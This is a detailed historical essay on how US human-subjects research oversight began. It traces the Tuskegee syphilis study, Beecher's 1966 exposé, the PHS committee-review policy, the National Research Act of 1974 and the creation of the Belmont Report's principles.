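# Origins of US human-subjects oversight: Tuskegee, the National Research Act and the Belmont Report

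## The Tuskegee syphilis study, 1932–1972

Human-subjects oversight is the system of rules and committees that protects the people researchers study. Most of the US system dates from a short period. In 1966 investigators still largely decided for themselves how to treat the people in their studies. By 1979 federal rules called for committee review, and a national commission had set out three ethical principles in the Belmont Report. Several scandals contributed to this change. The best known is the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service (PHS) followed the course of untreated syphilis in Black men in Macon County, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972.

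A human subject is a living person whom researchers study through intervention, interaction or the use of identifiable private information. Researchers who draw a person's blood, or only read their named medical file, are studying a human subject. Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in research after receiving and understanding adequate information about it. Someone who agrees because a doctor lied about the purpose has not given informed consent.

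International documents called for consent well before the Tuskegee study ended. In 1947, American judges at Nuremberg, ruling on Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners, listed ten conditions for acceptable experiments, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first made the subject's voluntary consent essential, and others required experimenters to avoid unnecessary suffering and let subjects stop. The World Medical Association's 1964 Declaration of Helsinki called for doctors to weigh the risks of research against its expected benefits and to obtain consent, with more latitude when the research was part of a patient's treatment. Neither document was US law, and no American agency enforced either.

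### Origins and purpose

The study grew out of a treatment program. In 1929 the PHS, with money from the Julius Rosenwald Fund, a philanthropic foundation, began testing Black residents of six southern counties for syphilis. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study* gives an infection rate of 39.8 percent among 3,684 people in Macon County, nearly 1,400 of whom began treatment. That rate was probably too high. Mohamed's *The Tuskegee Syphilis Study (1932–1972)* cites the physician Benjamin Roy's finding that the survey's blood tests produced many false positives. The PHS concluded that mass treatment in the rural South was feasible, but the Depression ended the funding for it.

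Taliaferro Clark, who ran the PHS's venereal disease division, then saw another use for Macon County, which he called a "ready-made situation" for observing latent syphilis, the stage after the early sores and rash have gone (Brandt, 1978). A patient can stay in that stage for decades without symptoms, or the disease can go on to attack the heart, blood vessels or nervous system. Surgeon General Hugh Cumming expected the results to bear on whether latent cases needed treatment at all. *Racism and Research*, by the historian Brandt, is the fullest account of the study and draws on PHS letters in the National Archives.

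The Tuskegee study had a precedent in Oslo, where a clinic withheld treatment from almost 2,000 syphilis patients between 1890 and 1910 because its chief thought the mercury ointments of the day were useless. A follow-up of 473 of them found that 27.9 percent had lost all symptoms, and its author estimated that as many as 70 percent of people with syphilis went through life without inconvenience from it. The other 30 percent were in danger, so textbooks of the time recommended treating latent syphilis. J. E. Moore, a leading American specialist, called the Oslo study an experiment never to be repeated. Yet Moore advised the PHS on the Tuskegee study, and wrote that syphilis in Black patients was "almost a different disease from syphilis in the white."

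Clark and his colleagues also assumed that Black men would not seek or continue treatment, and therefore that observing them without treating them would not change the course of their disease. They called the project a "study in nature", meaning observation without intervention. Brandt's central argument is that the PHS made this assumption come true, first by deceiving the men and then by keeping treatment from them.

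### Recruitment and deception

Clark sent the physician Raymond Vonderlehr to Tuskegee in September 1932 to find men between 25 and 60 with latent syphilis. Each man was to have a physical examination, X-rays and a spinal tap, and the project was to last about six months. The PHS had expected 35 percent of the people Vonderlehr tested to have syphilis, but only about 20 percent did, and far more of them than it expected had already sought treatment.

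The men came forward because PHS doctors promised them free treatment. The doctors told them they had "bad blood", a local term that covered syphilis, anemia and fatigue. Vonderlehr gave most of them a mercury ointment that did nothing, and gave some of the younger men inadequate doses of neoarsphenamine, an arsenic drug then in standard use. He asked Clark for more supplies, saying the men would stop coming without them, and wrote that he wanted "to keep the main purpose of the work from the negroes".

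The PHS even presented a diagnostic spinal tap to the men as treatment. Doctors drew fluid from the lower back with a needle to check whether syphilis had reached the nervous system. The procedure is often painful and does not treat the disease, but the letter calling the men in described it as their "last chance for special free treatment". Clark left it until last so that complaints from the first men would not frighten off the rest.

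In the summer of 1933 Vonderlehr, soon to be Clark's successor, proposed to follow the men for another five to ten years. O. C. Wenger, who ran a federal venereal disease clinic in Arkansas, agreed: "we have no further interest in these patients until they die." The doctors regarded only autopsies as conclusive. They now also recruited uninfected men as a control group. CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* gives the totals as 399 men with syphilis and 201 without. When men in the control group caught syphilis, the doctors moved them into the other group, which spoiled the comparison because it depended on keeping the original groups intact.

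To keep the men in the study for life, the PHS offered examinations, hot meals, transport and burial money. From 1935, the Milbank Memorial Fund paid about $50 per man for funerals, and families agreed to an autopsy in return. Funerals mattered greatly in the county, and PHS doctors later wrote that they could not have secured the families' cooperation without this payment. Eunice Rivers, a Black nurse, kept in touch with the men for the full forty years, drove them to examinations and handed out aspirin and tonic. Most of the men were poor sharecroppers who could not read. The Belmont Report later treated selecting such people to bear the burdens of research as a question of justice.

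The Tuskegee Institute, the Black college in the county, let the study use its hospital and its good name. Cumming wrote personally to its head, R. R. Moton, for help. The PHS gave the hospital's director, Eugene Dibble, a temporary federal appointment because Wenger thought the men would trust a Black doctor who also worked for the government, and would come to his hospital to die. Brandt is fairly sure that Moton and Dibble understood the study and supported it. But Joshua Williams, an intern who helped take blood samples in 1932, told federal investigators in 1973 that the staff had thought the study was a service for local people and did not know it was research. Brandt thinks Rivers did not fully understand the dangers.

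### Keeping the men untreated

From 1934 the PHS worked to keep other doctors from treating the men. Vonderlehr met local Black physicians and asked for their cooperation, and the PHS gave doctors in the county lists of the subjects and asked them to send the men back if they sought care. When the state health department brought a mobile venereal disease clinic to Tuskegee in the early 1940s, the PHS warned the clinic not to treat the men. In 1941 the Army drafted several of the men and ordered them to start treatment. The PHS gave the draft board 256 names to exempt, and the board complied.

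Penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis by 1943, according to CDC, and doctors could get it easily by the end of that decade or soon after. It cured the infection and was far safer than arsenic and mercury. Brandt found no sign that the PHS ever considered giving it to the men. Treating them would have ended the study, since its purpose was to see what happened without treatment. Vonderlehr is on record as worrying that antibiotics might have "interfered" with the project.

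Researchers reported the study openly to the medical profession, publishing 13 reports between 1936 and 1973. The reports made plain that untreated syphilis was seriously harming the men. In the first, 16 percent of the men with syphilis showed no sign of illness, compared with 61 percent of the controls. Ten years later, the researchers reported that the share of men who had died was nearly twice as large in the syphilitic group as among the controls, and they estimated the loss of life expectancy at about 20 percent. In 1955 they reported that syphilis had directly killed slightly more than 30 percent of the syphilitic men they had autopsied. The Encyclopedia of Alabama notes that physicians occasionally raised ethical objections at meetings, but the PHS doctors dismissed them.

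Brandt attributes how long the study lasted partly to racism and partly to bureaucracy. No government office regularly reviewed whether the study was still worth doing or had ever been right. Responsibility passed from one generation of doctors to the next, and in 1957 the whole venereal disease unit moved to what is now the CDC, according to Georgia State University Library's *U.S. Public Health Service Syphilis Study at Tuskegee*. Officials at a 1965 meeting there mentioned race "briefly" and decided it would not affect the study.

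In 1969 the agency convened a group of physicians to decide whether to end the study, with no one to represent the men. One physician argued for ending it and treating them. The rest wanted to continue, and one of them, J. Lawton Smith, urged the others to take advantage of a study that nobody could repeat. James Lucas, an official in the venereal disease branch, conceded in a memo that nothing learned from the study would prevent, find or cure a single infectious case, but he still recommended continuing it.

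### Exposure and redress

Peter Buxtun, who traced venereal disease cases in San Francisco, brought the first successful challenge to the study. In 1966 he heard a colleague talk about it, then requested and obtained its reports from the PHS. Between 1966 and 1969 he wrote a series of letters to his superiors questioning the study's ethics. The physician Martin Tobin, interviewed in Newswise's *The Tuskegee Syphilis Study 50 Years Later. Why It Still Matters*, says that officials told Buxtun the study was too important to science to stop and rebuffed him for six and a half years. Buxtun then gave his material to the Associated Press, and Jean Heller's story ran on July 25, 1972. Its opening sentence, reprinted in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *The Tuskegee Syphilis Study revelation's legacy 50 years later* (2022), described "human guinea pigs" who had gone without proper treatment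 and died of syphilis.

That August, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), the PHS's parent department, appointed an advisory panel of nine people, five of them Black. In October the panel advised HEW to stop the study, and in November HEW announced its end. The Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge I* (1973) contains two separate findings that later summaries, including CDC's, tend to merge. The first is that the study was "ethically unjustified in 1932", because nobody should face avoidable risk of death or harm without free and intelligent consent, and the panel found no evidence that participants had given it. The second is that the long-term study was scientifically unsound and its results were "disproportionately meager" compared with the known risks.

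Brandt thought the panel was too lenient toward the PHS. Its members wrote that "submitting voluntarily is not informed consent", as if the men had volunteered for an experiment and had merely been told too little about it. Letters in the National Archives, which the panel did not consult, show that PHS doctors told the men they were getting treatment. The panel also dwelt on the failure to supply penicillin as if it were an oversight, when the study was designed to withhold treatment. Both criticisms seem right, and they matter for the oversight that followed, because a consent requirement does little to stop researchers who are prepared to lie unless someone else also reviews their plans.

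The Senate then held hearings in 1973, and Congress passed a federal research law in 1974. Fred Gray, a civil rights lawyer from Alabama, sued on behalf of the men and their families, and the government settled in 1974 for $10 million. CDC's *About The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee* lists the shares as $37,500 for each living man with syphilis, $15,000 for the heirs of each who had died, $16,000 for each living control and $5,000 for the heirs of each control who had died. The government also began to pay for the survivors' medical care, and in 1975 it extended this to wives, widows and children. President Bill Clinton formally apologized on May 16, 1997. The last of the men died in January 2004. Nobody was prosecuted, although Alabama law required doctors to report and treat venereal disease during the whole period of the study.

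### Disputed facts and a common error

The men in the syphilitic group already had late latent syphilis when the PHS recruited them, as the CDC points out, citing the study's own 1936 report. The common belief that government doctors injected them with the disease is false. The PHS wronged these men by deceiving them and keeping them from treatment.

The number of deaths is much less certain than popular accounts suggest. Brandt writes that at least 28 men, and perhaps more than 100, died directly of advanced syphilis. The higher figure appears to be a projection from the 1955 report's estimate, which he cites, that 30.4 percent of the untreated men would die of syphilitic lesions. For 399 men, that comes to about 121. Other accounts have altered these numbers. *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005), a medical journal article, reports that 28 men had died of syphilis and another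 100 were "suffering from related complications" when the study ended. That is hard to reconcile with Brandt's figure of 74 test subjects still alive in 1972.

The usual count of infected relatives is 40 wives and 19 children. Mohamed repeats it without a source, while the CDC refers only to "some women". Even a careful count would not show how many of these infections the study caused. A wife might have caught syphilis before 1932, and late latent syphilis is generally not infectious, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama. But Moore's 1933 textbook warned that any patient with latent syphilis might infect others. The PHS made no attempt to protect the families.

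Defenders of the study have argued that the men lost little because the treatments of 1932 were weak and poisonous. The drugs were toxic, and a course often lasted more than a year. The advisory panel thought that a properly designed study with informed subjects might have been justifiable before penicillin. But Moore estimated that treatment cut the risk of progression, relapse or death in latent syphilis from 25–30 percent to about 5 percent, and in 1932 the PHS published a paper by him and six other experts in favor of treating it. The PHS had also promised to treat the infected people in Macon County whom it did not want for the study, so it is hard to believe that its doctors thought the treatment worthless. The defenders' argument is stronger for the later years. The physician R. H. Kampmeier held that by 1950 penicillin would have done nothing for these men, and it may well have come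 too late for those who already had organ damage from the disease.

Even so, by 1952 almost 30 percent of the test subjects had received some penicillin, though only 7.5 percent had received what Brandt calls adequate doses. The number of local doctors who went along with the PHS's request is unknown. Historical accounts differ on how the study began. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama, the PHS treated the men at first and stopped as costs rose, but Brandt interprets the letters as showing that it never intended to treat them.

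### Effects on trust in medicine

Writers on American health care often name Tuskegee as the reason many Black Americans distrust doctors and stay out of medical research. The strongest evidence of lasting harm comes from *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (Alsan and Wanamaker, 2016). The two economists reasoned that news of the study in 1972 should have most affected the people who most resembled its victims, older Black men living near Tuskegee.

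The economists compared the change in contacts with doctors among Black men aged 45 to 74, from before the disclosure to after it, with the change among white men, or among Black women, of the same ages. The gap between the groups widened more in places closer to Tuskegee. For each standard deviation of closeness, older Black men had 1.29 fewer contacts with doctors per year relative to white men and 0.97 fewer relative to Black women, a fall of 20 to 30 percent from their earlier average. Their death rates rose by roughly 3.5 percent relative to white men and 7 percent relative to Black women. From this the economists calculated that the disclosure had cut Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years, about 35 percent of the gap with white men in 1980. In the journal version, Alsan and Wanamaker (2018) raised the figure to 1.5 years.

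Alsan and Wanamaker tested the result in several ways. The pattern disappeared when they compared white men with white women. When they substituted other places for Tuskegee on the map, the effect for the real Tuskegee was larger than for 92 to 98 percent of the substitutes. In a 1998 survey, Black men living nearer to Macon County also trusted doctors less. The weakness is that they used distance as a proxy for knowing about the syphilis study, since the health and death records do not show who had heard of it. Anything else that harmed older Black men in particular after 1972, and did so more in and around Alabama, would produce the same pattern. They adjusted for local unemployment and imprisonment and found little change, but could not rule out every such cause.

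One critic, in The Incidental Economist's *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?*, accepted the statistics but doubted that one event could explain so much of the problem. The economists replied that they had attributed only the 35 percent to it, not the whole problem. That is still a very large effect for one piece of news, so the figure is safer to read as an upper estimate.

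*The legacy of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* (Katz, Green and colleagues, 2008) surveyed 826 adults in three cities and found no link between willingness to take part in research and either having heard of the Tuskegee study or knowing its details. *Awareness of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study and the US Presidential Apology* (Katz, Kegeles and colleagues, 2008), a related survey of 1,133 adults in four cities, found that Black respondents were nearly four times as likely as white respondents to have heard of Tuskegee, and two to three times as likely to be willing to join a study despite having heard of it. The researchers suggested that the story had shocked white respondents more because it clashed with what they expected of doctors.

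Awareness of the Tuskegee study varies widely between surveys. *Is there a legacy of the U.S. Public Health Syphilis Study* (2013) covered 510 African Americans and 253 Latinos in Los Angeles. Few of them had heard of the study, so it could hardly have kept them out of research. By contrast, the Pew Research Center (2022) found that three quarters of Black adults nationally had heard or read at least a little about it. The Association of Health Care Journalists cautions that the studies disputing Tuskegee's influence predate social media, which has spread the story. *Are Racial and Ethnic Minorities Less Willing to Participate in Health Research?* points out that low enrollment is also a poor measure of distrust, because people cannot join a study that nobody has told them about.

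The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Alsan and Wanamaker studied whether older men went to the doctor in the years just after the news broke, and found the effect mainly among those with little education and low incomes. The surveys asked city residents of all ages, decades later, whether they would join a hypothetical study. Tuskegee could therefore have kept many men in the Deep South away from doctors in the 1970s even if it explains very little about who enrolls in clinical trials today.

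## Beecher's 1966 article and the National Research Act of 1974

Six years before the Tuskegee story broke, Henry Beecher, a prominent doctor and professor of anesthesia at Harvard, told the American medical profession that researchers at respected institutions were risking patients' health without the patients' knowledge. *Ethics and clinical research* (Beecher, 1966), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, described 22 such studies without naming the researchers. The article is famous as a starting point of modern oversight, but the government had already begun to require committee review by the time it appeared, and Beecher had little faith in committees.

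### Beecher's evidence

Beecher first wrote at length about the ethics of experiments in 1959, but few people noticed. In the spring of 1965 he addressed journalists instead, at a conference in Michigan that the drug company Upjohn had organized. He described 18 examples and said that ethical breaches were "by no means rare, but are almost, one fears, universal". The talk made the front page of the *Boston Globe*. Harkness, Lederer and Wikler report in *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research* that Beecher then added 32 examples and sent the paper to the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which rejected it. The *New England Journal of Medicine* accepted it after several rounds of revision, which reduced the 50 examples to 22.

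Beecher's published claim was weaker than what he had told journalists, and the list of studies was shorter. He wrote only that unethical or questionably ethical procedures were "not uncommon", and he blamed thoughtlessness more than willful disregard of patients' rights. His 22 examples could not show how common such studies were. The sociologist Bernard Barber and his colleagues later interviewed researchers about their own work and concluded that most had high standards but that "a significant minority may not". Their conclusion supports Beecher's published claim but not the stronger one he had made to journalists.

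Beecher also left out the references to the published studies. He gave the editors a fully annotated copy, according to Rothman's *Strangers at the Bedside* (1991). He said publicly that he wanted to draw attention to widespread practices, not to individuals, but he privately admitted that a Harvard law professor had warned him that naming the researchers could expose them to lawsuits or prosecution. The English physician Maurice Pappworth named researchers in his 1967 book *Human Guinea Pigs*, but Harkness and colleagues think Beecher's milder approach had more immediate influence.

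One of the studies concerned strep throat, which can lead to rheumatic fever and heart damage. Penicillin usually prevents these complications. Researchers withheld it from 109 servicemen with strep infections. Two of them developed acute rheumatic fever and one developed a kidney inflammation. In a related study, researchers gave 500 men either a different drug or nothing. At least 25 of these men developed rheumatic fever, and one medical officer put the number as high as 70. None of the servicemen knew they were in an experiment.

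*The Ethics of Human Experiments*, a magazine article from July 1966, reported these figures and a defense of the researchers. When Charles Rammelkamp's team began the work at a Wyoming air base in 1949, nobody knew whether penicillin was the best treatment. Rammelkamp continued until 1953 because another investigator claimed it wasn't, and published the definitive results in 1954. The study Beecher condemned was part of the reason he could write that "it is known" that penicillin works. This is a good answer to the charge that the team withheld a drug it knew the men needed, but it does not excuse the secrecy, because real doubt about a treatment is a reason to tell people about it.

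In another example, researchers deliberately infected children with hepatitis at the Willowbrook State School on Staten Island, an institution for children with intellectual disabilities. The disease was already widespread in the school, and the parents had agreed to the study. Beecher objected that the published report did not say what the researchers had told the parents about the danger. The case is harder to judge than the penicillin study because the parents had consented, but the children were the ones who would fall ill.

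Beecher's third well-known example was already public when he wrote about it. In 1963 Chester Southam, a cancer researcher at the Sloan-Kettering Institute, and Emanuel Mandel, director of medicine at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, ran a study in which elderly patients received injections of live cancer cells. The doctors told the patients they were doing something experimental, but did not mention cancer cells or ask for written consent. New York's Board of Regents, which disciplined doctors, found both men guilty of fraud or deceit and unprofessional conduct, and put them on probation for a year. The PHS had partly funded the research, and *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects* (Frankel, 1972) describes how much this worried PHS officials.

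### Beecher's remedy and his critics

Beecher thought the best protection for a research subject was an intelligent, informed, conscientious, compassionate and responsible investigator, and he did not favor formal rules or review committees. He considered consent a necessary ideal but doubted that anyone could obtain it "in any fully informed sense". He also wanted journal editors to refuse improperly obtained data, even if it was valuable.

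Beecher's own career is a reason not to rely on the investigator to protect subjects. In the 1950s he tested mescaline and LSD on people who did not know what they were taking, as part of a secret search for a "truth serum" that involved American intelligence agencies. Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist* reports that he never publicly acknowledged this work. The nearest he came was a remark in 1965 that work in his laboratory "could have been criticized". Beecher was eminent and well informed, and he was discussing the moral problems of human experiments with colleagues as early as 1952, but this did not protect his subjects.

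Some colleagues complained that Beecher had broken professional etiquette by going to the press, and that he had presented exceptional cases as normal ones. In *The Unethical in Medical Ethics* (1975), Franz Ingelfinger, of the *New England Journal*, praised Beecher's courage but attacked his imitators for judging old experiments by new standards, and gave the outcry over Tuskegee as an example. His objection has some merit for the penicillin study but much less for Tuskegee, where PHS doctors wrote to one another about hiding the purpose of the study from the men.

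### Committee review before the article

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the research arm of the PHS, opened a research hospital, the Clinical Center, in 1953. The hospital's rules of November 17 that year required a committee to review every study on healthy volunteers. The committee reviewed studies on patients only if someone referred them for unusual hazard or a departure from accepted practice. Officials thought that routine review of these studies would intrude on the relationship between doctor and patient. Frankel gives the rules in detail, and they were narrower than some later accounts suggest, which say that all human research at the Clinical Center needed a committee's approval from 1953.

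Scientists elsewhere who received NIH grants had even more freedom. Expert panels judged the scientific merit of their proposals but had no set ethical principles to apply. Of the 52 university departments of medicine that replied to a 1962 survey, only nine had a written procedure for clinical research, and only two of those procedures applied to clinical research in general.

James Shannon, the director of the NIH, had been troubled by a surgeon who transplanted an animal's kidney into a patient without consulting anyone at his university. In early 1964 Shannon had a small group under Robert Livingston, an NIH official, study the problem. In November the group reported that an NIH code would likely "inhibit, delay, or distort" research. Shannon found this "wholly unsatisfactory". He proposed review by an investigator's peers to the National Advisory Health Council, a body of outside advisers,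 which endorsed the idea on December 3, 1965.

Surgeon General William Stewart turned it into policy on February 8, 1966, four months before Beecher's article. Stewart (1966), in *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation*, made PHS grants for clinical research conditional on prior review by "a committee of his institutional associates", meaning the investigator's colleagues. The committee had to consider three things:

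- the rights and welfare of the subjects
- whether the methods of obtaining informed consent were appropriate
- the risks and potential medical benefits

These committees were the forerunners of today's institutional review boards (IRBs), which must approve studies on human subjects before they start. In July 1966 Stewart extended the policy to all PHS grants for research, training and demonstration projects, and allowed each institution to give one general assurance of compliance instead of a separate one for every application. In December he clarified that the policy covered the behavioral and social sciences, though some of those studies might not need fully informed consent. HEW adopted a similar policy for all its grants and contracts in 1971.

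None of this applied to research by the PHS's own staff, such as the Tuskegee study. In 1967, five years before that study ended, the PHS introduced committee review for its staff's research under separate guidelines, which did not require committees to keep checking a study after it began.

### Scandal or liability

Historians disagree about what produced the 1966 policy. Schneider (2005), in *The Establishment of Institutional Review Boards in the U.S. Background History*, calls it "the direct result of an exposé", referring to Beecher's. Beecher's article came too late to have caused the policy, so this explanation depends on his 1965 talk. But PHS and NIH officials had begun serious discussions in late 1963, and Livingston was planning his study by February 1964, a year before Beecher spoke in Michigan. Frankel concludes that momentum within the PHS was already strong. Stark (2011), in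 *Behind Closed Doors*, also considers a longer period, using archives to trace how the rules developed over the decades after the Second World War.

Fear of legal trouble was certainly part of the officials' thinking. At the Council's meeting in September 1965, one participant said that if the Brooklyn cancer case came to court, the PHS would "look pretty bad" for having no way of even noticing such problems. In a related lawsuit, the hospital demanded that the PHS take over its defense. The PHS refused, and the case was settled. Shannon told the same meeting that keeping the government out of trouble was a "minor" responsibility, and that the major one was to help sound clinical research flourish. These remarks come from a transcript made at the time, whereas much of Frankel's evidence comes from interviews with the officials, who may have remembered their motives too favorably.

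Scandal and liability are hard to separate as reasons for the policy, because the Brooklyn scandal made the legal risk obvious. Beecher's talk probably added pressure for a policy that was already on its way. The Brooklyn case mattered more to the PHS, which had helped pay for the research.

### The politics of 1972–1974

Scandal played a much clearer part in the 1974 law. Lau (2024), in *Commemorating the 50th Anniversary of the National Research Act*, gives the official view that the law was a direct response to outrage over Tuskegee. The bioethicist Carl Elliott, in The Hastings Center's *The Overlooked Father of Modern Research Protections*, begins a few months before the Tuskegee story broke in July 1972. That January, a television report exposed conditions at Willowbrook. Soon afterwards Martha Stephens, an English teacher at the University of Cincinnati, called in the press to protest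 a study there in which doctors irradiated cancer patients' whole bodies. The Pentagon had funded the study to learn how much radiation a soldier could withstand.

Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired a subcommittee on health, was already holding hearings on medical abuses. In November 1972 he called for a federal policy on human experiments, and in February 1973 he began hearings on Tuskegee. Senator Hubert Humphrey wanted to go further and create a national board to regulate and review all federally funded medical research. Elliott places Humphrey's bill after the hearings, but Humphrey had introduced a version in 1972 that would also have let the board stop particular studies. Senator Jacob Javits introduced a more modest bill that year, which would have written most of HEW's existing requirements into law.

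The panel that HEW had appointed to investigate the Tuskegee study supported Humphrey's idea. Its final report called for a permanent National Human Investigation Board, independent of HEW because HEW both conducted and funded research (Katz, Brown and colleagues, *Report on Charge III*, 1973). The board would write detailed rules, publish important decisions, hear appeals and run an insurance plan for injured subjects. The medical profession fought Humphrey's bill, which failed. Kennedy then introduced the bill that became the National Research Act, and President Nixon signed it on July 12, 1974.

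HEW proposed regulations in October 1973 and published them in final form on May 30, 1974, six weeks before Nixon signed the Act. The regulations therefore preceded the Act, although it is commonly said to have led to them. Congress gave HEW 240 days to issue rules on review boards, and in a March 1975 notice HEW adopted the May 1974 regulations, with amendments, as the rules the Act required.

### What the Act required

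The first half of the National Research Act (1974) covers the training of scientists, and the second half set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which was to study both biomedical and behavioral research. The Secretary of HEW was to appoint its eleven members from medicine, law, ethics, theology, the sciences and other fields. Exactly five members, one short of a majority, had to have done research on human subjects.

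Congress asked the Commission to identify the basic ethical principles that should underlie research on human subjects, to develop guidelines from them, and to recommend ways for HEW to apply those guidelines. It had to consider at least five matters:

- the boundary between research and routine medical practice
- the weighing of risks against benefits
- the selection of subjects
- the meaning of informed consent in different settings
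- ways to monitor review boards and enforce their decisions

The Commission also had to study consent by children, prisoners and people in mental institutions, and the use of psychosurgery (brain surgery meant to change behavior or emotions). Its most urgent topic was research on living fetuses. Until the Commission made its recommendations on that subject, HEW could not conduct or support such research except to help the fetus survive.

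The Commission could only advise, but the Secretary had to respond to its recommendations on HEW's research rules. He had 60 days to publish each recommendation and invite comments. Within another 180 days, he had to decide whether the proposed action was appropriate. If he rejected it, he had to publish his reasons. If he accepted it, he had to act as quickly as feasible.

The Act also required any institution applying for a grant or contract under the Public Health Service Act, the main federal health statute, to assure HEW that it had an "Institutional Review Board" to protect the rights of human subjects. The requirement covered research "conducted at or sponsored by" the institution, which on its face includes studies that HEW did not fund. But it applied only to applicants for these grants and contracts, so it did not cover a study that the PHS ran with its own staff, as it had at Tuskegee.

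### Compromise and the case for local review

Elliott calls the Act "a watered-down political compromise", though also a significant improvement on what came before. He is right about the compromise on power. Humphrey wanted a body that could regulate research, but Congress created a temporary Commission that could only make recommendations. The permanent council that was to follow it would also only advise. More than 700 institutions had already set up review boards to satisfy the PHS or HEW. The Act made the requirement for boards permanent, because a later Secretary could not drop a rule that Congress had written into law.

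There were still good reasons to keep review local. The NIH awarded more than 11,000 research grants in 1970, and slightly over 30 percent of them involved human subjects, so a single national committee would have had to review over 3,000 projects from that agency alone. Officials also believed that research was too varied for one set of detailed rules, and that scientists would take ethics more seriously if their own institutions were responsible for it. Riley (2013) describes the result as "audited self-regulation", in which institutions supervise their own researchers and the government checks that they have a system for doing so.

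This arrangement is weak because the supervisors have an interest in the outcome. Edgar and Rothman (1995), in *The Institutional Review Board and Beyond*, asked whether it made sense for institutions that depend on the money and fame from clinical research to appoint the committees that monitor it. The Tuskegee panel found in 1973 that HEW's standards were vague and that the committees often enforced the consent requirement so poorly that researchers obtained consent "in form alone and not in substance". It also found that the committees worked in isolation and did not publish their decisions, so each had to answer the same hard questions on its own.

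The panel still wanted to keep committees at each institution, but with clearer tasks and under a national board that would write the rules and settle disputes. The case for local committees is therefore a weak argument against Humphrey's board, because the country could have had both. Congress kept the local committees and gave the national role to a commission that had two years to do its work and no power to enforce its recommendations.

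## The National Commission and the Belmont Report, 1974–1979

The National Commission met every month for nearly four years, about twice as long as Congress had first allowed it. Kenneth Ryan, chief of staff at the Boston Hospital for Women, chaired it. Five of the eleven commissioners were scientists. The others were three lawyers, two professors of ethics with religious training, and Dorothy Height, president of the National Council of Negro Women. The commissioners spent most of their time on rules for particular kinds of research. The Belmont Report, the short statement of principles that made them famous, was a side task. Tom Beauchamp, the young philosopher who drafted most of it, thought he got the worst job on the staff because he was its newest member.

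### How the commissioners worked

Congress wanted an early answer on fetal research, so the commissioners studied that first and reported in July 1975. HHS's *Related Historical Documents from the National Commission* lists later reports on prisoners (October 1976), psychosurgery (March 1977), children (September 1977), people institutionalized as mentally infirm (February 1978) and review boards (September 1978), among others.

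The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked for the Commission, described its method in *Equity and Principles* (1982). The commissioners took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it in detail with easier ones. To judge a study of five-year-olds, they might ask how it differed from the same study in adults. They almost always came close to agreement, even on details, though someone had joked beforehand that they would settle "matters of eternal principle" by a vote of six to five. They never split between scientists and nonscientists.

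In 2004 the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees the department's human-subjects rules, interviewed several people who had taken part. Their memories differ on who did the writing. Albert Jonsen, a commissioner who was then a Catholic priest and taught medical ethics, says in HHS's *Albert Jonsen* that the commissioners wrote the reports themselves, sometimes at a typewriter in an NIH hallway. Beauchamp says in HHS's *Tom Beauchamp* that the staff did much of the work between meetings, and that Barbara Mishkin, the assistant staff director, often wrote more than anyone else.

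### From eight principles to three

In February 1976 the commissioners spent four days at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont Conference Center in Maryland, which gave the report its name. Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi (2022) reconstructed the discussion from the transcripts in *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles*. Karen Lebacqz, a professor of Christian ethics, proposed seven principles: respect for self-determination, two principles on benefits and harms to subjects, two on benefits and harms to other people, distributive justice (fair shares) and compensatory justice (making up for past wrongs). Toulmin added an eighth, protection of the weak and powerless. Joseph Brady, a behavioral scientist, then grouped them under beneficence, freedom and justice.

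"Freedom" later became "respect for persons", a broader idea that also covered Toulmin's eighth principle. Beauchamp joined the staff after the retreat, and his job was to work out what the three principles meant. He asked the staff director, Michael Yesley, who said he wasn't sure and doubted that the commissioners were either.

The commissioners thought his draft was too philosophical for review board members, so he removed the references to Kant and Mill. By his estimate, their discussion of the report in formal session fills fewer than 100 pages of transcript. They approved the wording in June 1978.

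The Commission issued *The Belmont Report* on September 30, 1978, with letters to the President, both houses of Congress and the Secretary of HEW. HEW published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on April 18, 1979, which is why writers give both years. Most of the Commission's other reports recommended specific actions, but for this one the Commission asked HEW to adopt the whole text as department policy.

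### The line between research and practice

The *Belmont Report* (1979), by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, fills about five pages of the Federal Register. It begins by distinguishing practice from research to establish which activities a committee should review. It defines practice as interventions "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client" that have a reasonable expectation of success. It defines research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis, permit conclusions and so contribute to generalizable knowledge, meaning knowledge that applies beyond the people in the study.

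The Belmont Report distinguishes research from medical practice by its purpose, not its novelty. A doctor who compares two standard drugs to learn which works better is doing research, but a surgeon who improvises because it may help the patient is not. The commissioners still wanted doctors to study radically new procedures formally at an early stage, and they wanted a committee to review any activity that contained an element of research.

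Beauchamp and Saghai report that the commissioners debated oversight of ordinary practice and leaned toward more of it, but proposed no rules, largely for political reasons.

### Respect for persons and informed consent

Respect for persons requires researchers to acknowledge the autonomy of people who can make their own decisions and to protect people whose autonomy is diminished. An autonomous person can deliberate about personal goals and act accordingly. Young children cannot yet do this fully, and illness, mental disability or severe restrictions on liberty can take the capacity away.

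The two requirements can conflict, as they do for prisoners. Barring prisoners from research denies them a choice that other people have, but prison conditions may subtly push them into studies they would refuse if free. The commissioners called this a dilemma and did not resolve it in the report.

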